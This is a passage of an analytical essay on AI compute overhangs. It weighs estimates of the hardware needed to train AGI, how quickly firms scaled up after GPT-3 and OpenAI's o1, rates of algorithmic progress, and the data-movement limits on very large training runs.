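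Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. This one design, without modification, was enough for humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found. One objection is that somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but replies that they do happen, as with wheeled suitcases, which nobody made until long after it was possible.

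Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his AGI would take about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use about ten high-end chips for a couple of weeks. This roughly matches his total, since ten chips each doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second would need 23 days.

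The reasoning behind the estimate for running an AGI is in his earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023):

1. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, every second.
2. A computer can reproduce the effect of each signal with about one FLOP, although the report by Joe Carlsmith from which Byrnes starts allows up to 100.
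3. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip, without imitating neurons. Byrnes thinks this might save another factor of 100. His analogy is that a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing so.

Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough, and gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer of early 2023 would suffice. The third step is the weakest, and he admits that he doesn't justify its factor of 100. His conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it, since the first two steps alone give at most 10¹⁴. But if each signal took 100 FLOP, as Carlsmith allows, and direct programming saved no computation, the requirement would be 10¹⁶. The median of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was higher still, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after the first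 demonstration. Each copy would then need 300 of the $25,000 chips in the earlier example, worth $7.5 million in total, whereas on Byrnes's figure one chip could run ten copies.

Byrnes's 75% also applies to an AGI that people have already spent a few years making more efficient, so it is weak evidence about how much hardware the first version would need. The first premise depends on that amount.

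Other writers expect training to take more compute than Byrnes does. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain does 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 years, and predicts that AGI will take about as much training compute as GPT-4. One reason it gives is that a brain moves data in and out of memory as fast as it computes, while graphics processors can compute 100 to 1,000 times faster than they move data. The table compares several compute requirements with that of the $50 billion recipe.

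| Training requirement | FLOP | Runs that $50 billion of chips could complete in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 1,000,000 |
| About one human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 67,000 |
| GPT-4's training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| The $50 billion recipe | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 |

A reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a run as large as GPT-4's would cost around $13 million. So even if Byrnes underestimates the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, there is plenty of hardware for a method like the one he imagines. But Byrnes also thinks that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such an AGI once somebody published the method, so a rich firm would have no special advantage.

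### Replies to Byrnes

The main dispute in the replies is whether a weaker version would come first. Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, taking at most about two years, to far surpass humans. He expects it to attract little attention until then, because language models will do nearly everything better. If so, investors won't be able to increase their spending on the new method gradually, and Christiano's objection won't apply to it.

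One commenter, whom others in the thread call Ryan, expects a longer transition. He thinks people will first have an inefficient version, perhaps combined with language models, and will run it on a very large cluster because it first becomes useful at that scale. He expects somebody to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

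Another commenter argues that evolution improves a brain only through small steps that each help the animal. If the brain's algorithm has 20 important components, each was probably useful before the next arrived, so an AI with half of them should be useful too. Somebody replies with the analogy of copying a modern steam engine one part at a time. Engineers developed steam engines from cruder machines that worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last part is in place. The analogy is good if researchers succeed by copying the brain. It is less relevant if they invent the algorithm themselves, since they would keep whatever worked at each stage.

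Ryan's scenario is closest to the case of a rich firm and an expensive AGI. He suggests the first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. Using the lifetime figure in the table, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 30,000 chips costing $750 million would complete in four months. Any of the largest technology firms could easily supply the chips, but most universities and start-ups couldn't. He notes that scaling up would be even faster if the data centres built for language models were already available. On this view, the first premise could be true of a new method even though firms had used up nearly all the slack for the old one.

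### Modern chess software on old computers

Byrnes and his critics are both guessing about an algorithm that nobody has. For chess, we can measure in hindsight how well old hardware could have played with better software, and *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an attempt. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 specially made chess chips. Its algorithms were simple by today's standards.

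The experimenter simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. The experimenter slowed it down by limiting the number of positions it could examine in a game, then used old benchmarks to convert each limit into the speed of a historical computer, and thinks the error in this conversion is below 50%.

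At full speed on 2019 hardware, Stockfish had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of about 3,400. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 runs about 70 million, so an ordinary computer sold three years before Deep Blue's victory could have matched Kasparov if anybody had written the software. The post puts the overall hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

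The post also suggests that future algorithms in other fields will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. If that were true of the $50 billion recipe, a later version would need only $50 million to $500 million of chips. But chess is one narrow game, and Stockfish 8 finds moves mainly by searching through positions, not by using a large trained network. Leela Chess Zero, which does use a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware. The experiment also kept memory constant, so a real old computer might have done worse. An old machine may not have enough memory to run a large neural network, even slowly.

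The chess test measures the compute needed to play, not to develop the program. People may have needed modern computers to discover and tune the methods that run so well on a 486. Nobody in 1994 could have used the slack, because the software took about two more decades to write. Programmers used up the slack gradually as they improved the software. The result is therefore good evidence that hardware can contain a large hidden overhang, but it doesn't imply that anyone will exploit the overhang suddenly.

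### How fast methods improve

For language models, researchers usually measure this improvement as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that the improvement comes from better data as well as better algorithms, so the usual name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading. Byrnes collects several estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. A third estimate, from a study comparing prices of openly available models, is about threefold a year.

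In December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave a much higher estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a particular capability falls, including cases where later developers catch up with what others have already achieved. Its main analysis finds that the compute falls by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median of the measured trends is 16. Its overall estimate is 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

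The differences matter for the cost of a recipe. The table shows how the $50 billion of chips in the example would change at each rate if chip prices and the length of the run stayed the same.

| Estimate | Gain in one year | Cost of chips after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | $18 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Amodei | 4× | $12.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| MIRI, median trend | 16× | $3.1 billion | $195 million |
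| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | $2.5 billion | $125 million |
| MIRI, main analysis | 60× | $830 million | $14 million |

The higher figures are probably too high for this purpose. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* points out that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, strongly influence the result. Many people believe their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models could match them with far less compute, even if the best available methods had improved only moderately. The reader expects that without these two models, the analysis would roughly agree with earlier work.

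The MIRI figure still measures how much less hardware it takes to repeat an achievement that was wasteful the first time. A firm that rushed to build the first AGI by using hardware in place of efficient methods would leave a lot of room for such savings, but they would mostly help its imitators a year later. For a firm deciding whether the first AGI is within reach, the rates of three- or fourfold a year are more relevant. At threefold a year, a recipe that needs ten times the available hardware becomes feasible in about two years, even if nobody buys another chip.

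Extrapolating even these lower rates is risky, because much of the past improvement depended on using more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. They trained small models with and without the important innovations of the period. The innovations they tested explained a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that others in the literature explained another factor of less than 10.

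*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the algorithmic gains of the past decade came from innovations that save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. A firm with a huge cluster may therefore get a thousandfold improvement from a method that helps a hobbyist very little. Similarly, in the chess experiment, modern software had a smaller advantage on the slowest machines. Such improvements free up compute mainly for those who already own a lot of hardware, which fits the case of the rich firm better than Byrnes's scenario does.

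Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as weak evidence against inferring the size of future gains from past ones. If firms can no longer increase compute so quickly, measured algorithmic progress might slow too. Byrnes thinks the history of language models is irrelevant to brain-like AGI, because their long run of improvements reflects their reliance on data and compute. He may be right, but then that history doesn't support his own very low estimate.

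### From spare capacity to shortage

Newman argues that the world has moved from an overhang to a "compute crunch". He uses "overhang" more broadly than the writers discussed earlier. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. AI firms could therefore expand by redirecting existing resources. Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

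He also says installed capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown only about 170-fold between January 2022 and May 2026, so either growth was faster at first or one of the figures is imprecise. Capacity has grown extremely fast on either figure.

Demand has still grown faster. Newman attributes this mainly to AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer who runs several at once may use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Providers have tightened their usage limits. Rents for the H100, a four-year-old chip, had been falling but have recently started to rise sharply. These rents are the best evidence for his claim, because customers probably wouldn't pay more for old chips if newer ones were idle.

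The shortage shows that few AI chips are unused, but a firm can reassign chips that are busy. A laboratory whose largest training run occupies a tenth of its chips could enlarge the run tenfold by stopping its other experiments and turning away customers. So for a recipe that scales up the present method, the first premise still holds, but more weakly than in 2020. Firms would have to take most of the extra hardware from profitable work, and it would probably let them scale up by a factor of tens at most, not the hundreds or thousands that Jones could assume.

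The same shortage would be less of an obstacle to a more efficient method. Suppose all ten million chips in the invented world are busy. The $50 billion recipe would occupy a fifth of them. If a new method needs only 2,000 chips, or 0.02% of the supply, the builder can rent them by paying slightly more than other customers, who may not notice. If the finished AGI then runs at human speed on a single chip, the existing stock could run up to ten million copies.

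This assumes that the new method works well on chips that firms bought for language models. *Measuring hardware overhang* warns that if an AGI relies on a new type of hardware, the existing stock may be useless to it, and it would have to wait until factories had made enough of the new type. One of Byrnes's readers suggests that brain-like algorithms may need many long-distance connections, which current chips handle badly. But if the chips are suitable, every data centre that firms build to relieve the shortage increases the number of copies that a later, more efficient AGI could run at once.

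## What firms did after GPT-3 and after reasoning models

Hardware that could train an AGI is useless to a firm that doubts the training method would work. Nobody has published a method for training an AGI, so the best evidence about the third premise comes from two occasions when OpenAI showed that a method worked and richer firms could afford to scale it up. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and in September 2024 it released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem before answering. Other firms took years to go far beyond GPT-3 but began to match o1 within months.

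### The first hundredfold increase

Jones predicted in July 2020 that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months". The table lists GPT-3 and the largest known training runs that followed it. The figures for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 are estimates by Epoch AI. Those for Gopher, Megatron-Turing and PaLM come from the rule 6 × parameters × tokens, using the developers' published counts. Except for Gopher, the dates are announcement dates, so the runs ended somewhat earlier.

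| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | 0 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 (announced a year later) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 | 7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 17 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 34 |
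| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 43 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | 57 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 62 |

On these figures, the first hundredfold increase took three years and seven months. The first thousandfold increase took four years and nine months and came from xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023. The date of the hundredfold increase is less certain, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate low-precision. If GPT-4 took 50% more compute than estimated, it reached the hundredfold mark nine months before Gemini, but still almost three years after GPT-3. Meta, which was called Facebook when Jones named it as the other firm, first passed that mark with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024.

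The increase looks more like steady growth than the sudden use of an overhang. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years and a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years. Growth was slowest just after GPT-3, when Jones expected the rush. Fivefold annual growth would have led to a training run with 22 times GPT-3's compute by April 2022, but PaLM used eight times as much as GPT-3.

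Many developers copied GPT-3 at roughly its own size. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts five models with more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. So for the first two years, GPT-3 mostly led other firms to catch up.

### Jones's verdict on his prediction

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had published a model with many times more parameters, but it used only a small fraction of them for each token. Jones agreed that his post now looked "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He took "measured in months" to mean 18 months at most, and still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase in that time, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. PaLM, which fell slightly short of a tenfold increase, came out within 18 months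 of his reply, but nothing came close within 18 months of the original post.

He still thought that firms could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He thought his mistake was assuming that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he had. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and he knew of nobody else who had done so because of GPT-3, even in circles where he would have expected it. By February 2022 he was working at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, and was one of the many co-authors of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022).

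Jones was right that there was unused capacity and that firms could afford to use it. But he was wrong to treat the third of the six premises as a formality, because executives changed their minds much more slowly than he expected.

### Why Google did not build it first

Google invented the transformer, the architecture GPT-3 uses, and had far more money than OpenAI, so one of Jones's readers wondered whether Google had already trained a much larger model in secret. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, replied that it almost certainly hadn't, because neither of Google's two AI laboratories believed in scaling the way OpenAI's leading researchers did. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and it expected to use anything large it built in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind thought that AGI would require researchers to reproduce the human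 brain module by module. Each module might be huge, but people would have to invent it first.

Another participant found this hard to reconcile with competition, since any technology executive could look at GPT-3 and ask why a competitor had such a capability when their own firm didn't. The reply was that acting on that thought is harder than having it. For 15 years, executives at carmakers could have decided that electric cars were the future, yet the traditional firms were very slow to switch. Someone else in the thread added that the carmakers never seriously doubted that electric cars were the future, but always expected the change to be far enough away that a small research programme seemed enough.

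The comparison with carmakers shows two attitudes that would stop a firm from building quickly. The firm may think the method won't work, or it may accept that the method will work eventually but see no reason to hurry. But carmakers had factories, suppliers and dealers that depended on petrol engines, whereas a larger language model would not have made Google's data centres obsolete. The threat to Google's existing business, if there was one, came from chatbots, which could answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into its search engine.

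Later testimony from inside Google mostly supports Branwen. Co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at a university event in December 2025, which Stanford's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) transcribes. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as admitting that "we for sure messed up in that we underinvested". He said that Google hadn't taken the transformer very seriously after publishing it, hadn't necessarily invested in scaling up the compute, and was afraid to give the public a chatbot because chatbots "say dumb things". Brin was talking about 2017, when there was much less evidence for scaling than GPT-3 later provided, so his remarks explain Google's late start better than what it did after May 2020.

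The research community was not impressed at first either. According to *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a contribution to a later online debate, most people who initially reacted to the GPT-3 paper called it a disappointment, and OpenAI didn't even publicise it on Twitter. According to *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, opinion changed quickly. Within half a year the paper had won an award and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along. A year and a half after that, scaling seemed so obvious that people dismissed it as mere engineering, and both of Google's laboratories had made it a priority.

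### How long it took to copy GPT-3

Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, looked for every model with a design similar to GPT-3's and at least comparable compute, and found 13 by September 2022, including GPT-3 itself (*The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, 2022). DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months.

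| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These central estimates from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* are uncertain, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million for GPT-3's final run. Even so, $6 million was negligible for Meta, and $49 million would have been too. For start-ups and universities, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by finding experienced engineers. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute. Cottier concludes that they mainly lacked the insight that such models were useful and that scaling them up had predictable benefits. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped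 up imitators.

Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind already had such a project when Branwen wrote that it had none, although Irving's group wanted the models for research on communication and AI safety, not as a direct route to AGI. Seven months is therefore too short an estimate of how long a firm takes to respond if it has not already started. Cottier estimates that Google, which had been paying less attention, needed about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. A former Google engineer told him that the company clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI did, but may not have considered it a priority.

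Gopher also shows the risk of judging firms by what they publish. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. In the meantime, anyone who relied on announcements would have thought DeepMind was ignoring GPT-3. Cottier thinks the paper could have appeared nine months earlier.

Disbelief explains only part of the delay. All of Cottier's evidence concerns models of about GPT-3's size, while Jones had predicted one 100 times larger. OpenAI believed in scaling more firmly than anyone, yet it took 34 months to release a model with 68 times GPT-3's compute. After Google accepted scaling, its first big model was only eight times larger than GPT-3. Larger runs raised technical problems that even a firm convinced of scaling had to solve. OpenAI also wasn't one of the rich firms in 2020, and had much less money than Google.

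Branwen suggested in 2021 that GPT-3 had used up one kind of overhang, the hardware that an industrial research department can buy from its ordinary budget. A research director needed permission from higher up the company for anything much larger, though Branwen noted that the sums were still tiny by the standards of other industries, perhaps a tenth of what a drug company loses on a single failed medicine.

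### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The second case concerns a new stage of training. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, which has usually taken most of the compute. To make a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts a large number of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming exercises.
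2. For each attempt, it generates a long chain of reasoning and a final answer.
3. If the answer is correct, the training procedure changes the parameters to make similar chains more likely.
4. The developers repeat this with more problems, and the model's chains tend to become longer and more reliable.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its reasoning model R1 by rewarding only correct final answers, not the quality of the steps in between, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. OpenAI's o1 performed far better on science and mathematics questions than GPT-4o, its probable predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this gain to a new algorithm rather than to much more training compute.

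Rivals followed o1-preview faster than they had followed GPT-3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and published the method behind R1. Its test scores were very similar to o1's. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February. Four months after the GPT-3 paper, no other organisation had finished a model of GPT-3's class.

The compute for this stage began from a very small base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* assembles the few figures that developers have released or that outsiders can estimate:

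| Model | Developer | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | As a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |

DeepSeek's R1 is probably the best guide to o1's training. Microsoft and Nvidia needed less reinforcement learning because they first trained their models on chains of reasoning written by other reasoning models. R1's reasoning training cost about $1 million, excluding the experiments leading up to it and the roughly $6 million spent pre-training the underlying model.

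OpenAI then increased the compute tenfold between o1 and o3, according to a chart it showed when it announced o3. Epoch AI dates the two models four months apart. The presenters didn't explain the chart's compute axis, but it almost certainly shows compute for reasoning training only. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still answered about a quarter of the questions in a hard mathematics contest, which would be very unlikely if the axis measured all training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reasoning training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working fast to raise that to hundreds of millions and then billions.

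Growth at that pace couldn't last. If reasoning training started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would match all of Grok 3's training compute in less than a year. At fourfold yearly growth, Epoch AI's figure for training compute overall, the same increase would take almost five years. Once reasoning training is as large as the largest runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, and Epoch AI expected it to reach that size by 2026. According to a later analysis on LessWrong, developers got through the available orders of magnitude quickly in 2025 by starting with smaller models, which let them experiment faster.

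Epoch AI acknowledges that better data and algorithms may have contributed more to the improvement than the extra compute did, and it warns that developers might run short of suitable problems. This matters little for the third premise, since firms plainly believed that the compute was worth buying.

### Why the second response was faster

The most obvious difference is the price. At Jones's high estimate, a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have cost $364 million, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. Developers could make that stage many times larger before it noticeably affected their budgets. If it takes 1% of a model's compute, making it 100 times larger only doubles the total. In Branwen's terms, reasoning training opened a new overhang, one that research departments can use up without board approval. GPT-2, GPT-3's much cheaper predecessor, fits this pattern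 too. One of Jones's readers noted that Google Brain took only half a year to build a model eight times larger.

Firms also had more reason in 2024 than in 2020 to believe that investment in AI would succeed. ChatGPT had shown that language models could attract enormous numbers of customers, whereas in 2020 a sceptical executive could say that no one had ever made much money from one. Several years of scaling had mostly succeeded. The leading laboratories already had clusters and experienced staff, and they watched one another closely. Reasoning training was also easy to test, because a developer could try it on a small model and soon see whether its mathematics scores rose.

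All of these things changed between 2020 and 2024, so we can't tell from the two cases alone which mattered most. Developers' choices in 2025 provide more evidence. They rapidly enlarged the cheap new stage of training while becoming more cautious about pre-training, the expensive older stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about three times GPT-4's compute, came out in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely considered a disappointment. Reports had already appeared that companies no longer saw enough return from larger pre-training runs. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet Transformer notes that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

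The same firms, with the same general faith in compute, acted quickly when a small sum bought a large, visible gain, but hesitated when a large sum had recently bought a modest one. The hardware for bigger runs existed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. That is a monthly total of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the compute used to train Grok 4. Yet in September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Some developer may well have trained a larger model since, because the leading firms seldom disclose their compute, and Epoch AI can't estimate it for several important models.

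So the fast response to o1 supports the argument less than it first appears to. Firms quickly added a cheap improvement to models they already had, but the response includes no case of a firm making its largest total run many times larger within months.

### Rich firms that fell behind

A firm can also believe in a method, pay for it and still not get the best results. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* identifies five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs. In Newman's view, only OpenAI and Anthropic have succeeded. Meta has suffered from dysfunction and leadership changes and has never produced a leading general-purpose model. xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time but lost important staff, and it is handing one of them over to Anthropic because it can't use it. Google was unprepared for ChatGPT and has since put a massive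 effort into its Gemini models, but it hasn't kept up with the two leaders.

Newman wrote this in the second quarter of 2026, and a later ranking is consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and another OpenAI model at 162.

His judgement of Google is the most debatable of the three. He relies partly on a survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, though he concedes that those respondents may have favoured Anthropic. He also lists Google's advantages, including almost as much AI computing capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and thinks it would be unwise to count the company out. Google was the first to pass the hundredfold mark, unless GPT-4 did so earlier. The LessWrong analysis from late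 2025 predicted that OpenAI would release a new model in response to Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that Google was still competing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). No one can test that claim, but it implies that Google lost its chance because it was slow, not because it lacked ability.

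The other two firms, xAI and Meta, also had speed and conviction. In Epoch AI's records, xAI's data centre became the largest for AI in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and xAI doubled that within six months. A Meta site has also held the record. xAI carried out the largest known training run less than two years after its founding. It is the best example so far of a rich believer quickly buying the hardware and starting the run. Its later difficulties are a reason to doubt that the run would go well.

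How much this matters depends on how complete the recipe is. If nothing is missing, xAI could follow it as well as OpenAI could. But real publications leave out a great deal, and Newman's two leaders have, among other advantages, staff who know the missing details. The less complete the recipe, the fewer firms could build the AGI even if they believed it would work.

### Applying the two cases to AGI

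A recipe that costs $50 billion would resemble o1 in that firms in 2026 believe in large training runs much more than Google did in 2020. It would also resemble a much more expensive version of GPT-3, because the price is far beyond what a research department can spend on its own authority. An industry convinced of the value of large runs has never faced a single run that expensive. The two earlier episodes also aren't independent, since firms reacted quickly to o1 partly because they regretted reacting slowly to GPT-3. That experience might make them quick again, or one expensive failure might make them cautious.

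The methods in both cases turned out to work, which also makes the doubters look worse than they were. Google receives many proposals for ambitious research, and in 2020 it couldn't know that this one deserved a hundred times more money than the others. To judge how a firm would treat a working recipe for AGI, we would also need to know how often it turns down proposals that wouldn't work. A firm that funded every plausible $50 billion proposal would soon have no money left for the real one, so we should expect some delay while even a well-run company checks the evidence.

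Firms also stand to gain more from an AGI than they did from GPT-3 or o1. They could expect a better text generator from GPT-3 and better answers to difficult questions from o1, whereas an AGI could do most paid intellectual work. Executives might therefore pursue an AGI recipe that they gave even a 10% chance of working, though they would not have pursued a better chatbot at those odds. This favours a faster response than either precedent, but only if executives take the claim about what an AGI could do literally, and in 2020 hardly any did.

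Much would depend on whether the recipe gives useful results at small scale. Reinforcement learning did, so a sceptic could test it for $1 million or less and be convinced within weeks. GPT-3's developers could at least point to smaller models whose errors fell along a smooth curve. A method that does nothing impressive until someone has spent the full $50 billion would offer neither kind of evidence, and its supporters would have to persuade a board with theory alone. Then 2020 is the more relevant precedent, and the firm would probably need a leader who was already convinced.

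## The engineering of a run far larger than any before

Suppose the firm with $50 billion believes in the recipe, which has worked at small scale, and already has its two million chips installed and powered. The full run needs 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. The engineers still have to make all the chips work on one model for almost four months, and nobody has ever run a job of that size.

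### Splitting the model and moving data

Training repeats the same step many times:

1. The model makes predictions for a batch of training data.
2. The chips calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error.
3. They adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and the next step starts from the new values.

A model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide each step among many. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to do this:

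- **Data parallelism:** groups of chips process different parts of the batch, then combine their gradients before the update.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** each group handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share the arithmetic inside one layer and exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications.
- **Expert parallelism:** in models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, different chips hold different sub-networks.

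Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, for example, split the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the arithmetic within layers 8 ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined four kinds of splitting to train its largest Llama 3 model. The chips reached 43% of their theoretical speed in a cluster of 8,000 and 41% in one of 16,000, so doubling the cluster made each chip only slightly less efficient.

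Bigger clusters have to send data further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several buildings, where a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack.

Each chip also gets a smaller piece of the work as the cluster grows. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but moves about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls eightfold but the data movement only fourfold, so at some point the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

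Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that with the chips and methods of the time, the efficiency of a three-month run starts to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary gives the figure as 2 × 10²⁸. The $50 billion recipe is right at that limit. Beyond it, ten times as many chips would do only about five times as much work. At around 10³¹ FLOP, delays in sending messages would make the run impossible however many chips the firm bought.

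### The limit on useful batch size

The simplest way to give more chips enough work is to enlarge the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation for the progress made in one step:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size, which depends on how much the gradient varies between samples of data. A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress. A batch four times that size achieves 80%, so the firm gets 1.6 times the progress for four times the computation.

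The batch can't grow freely, so a larger run needs more steps, and each step must finish sooner. The table assumes 20 tokens of data per parameter, a run of ten million seconds and a batch of 100 million tokens. That batch size is close to what *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports for its model.

| Run | FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
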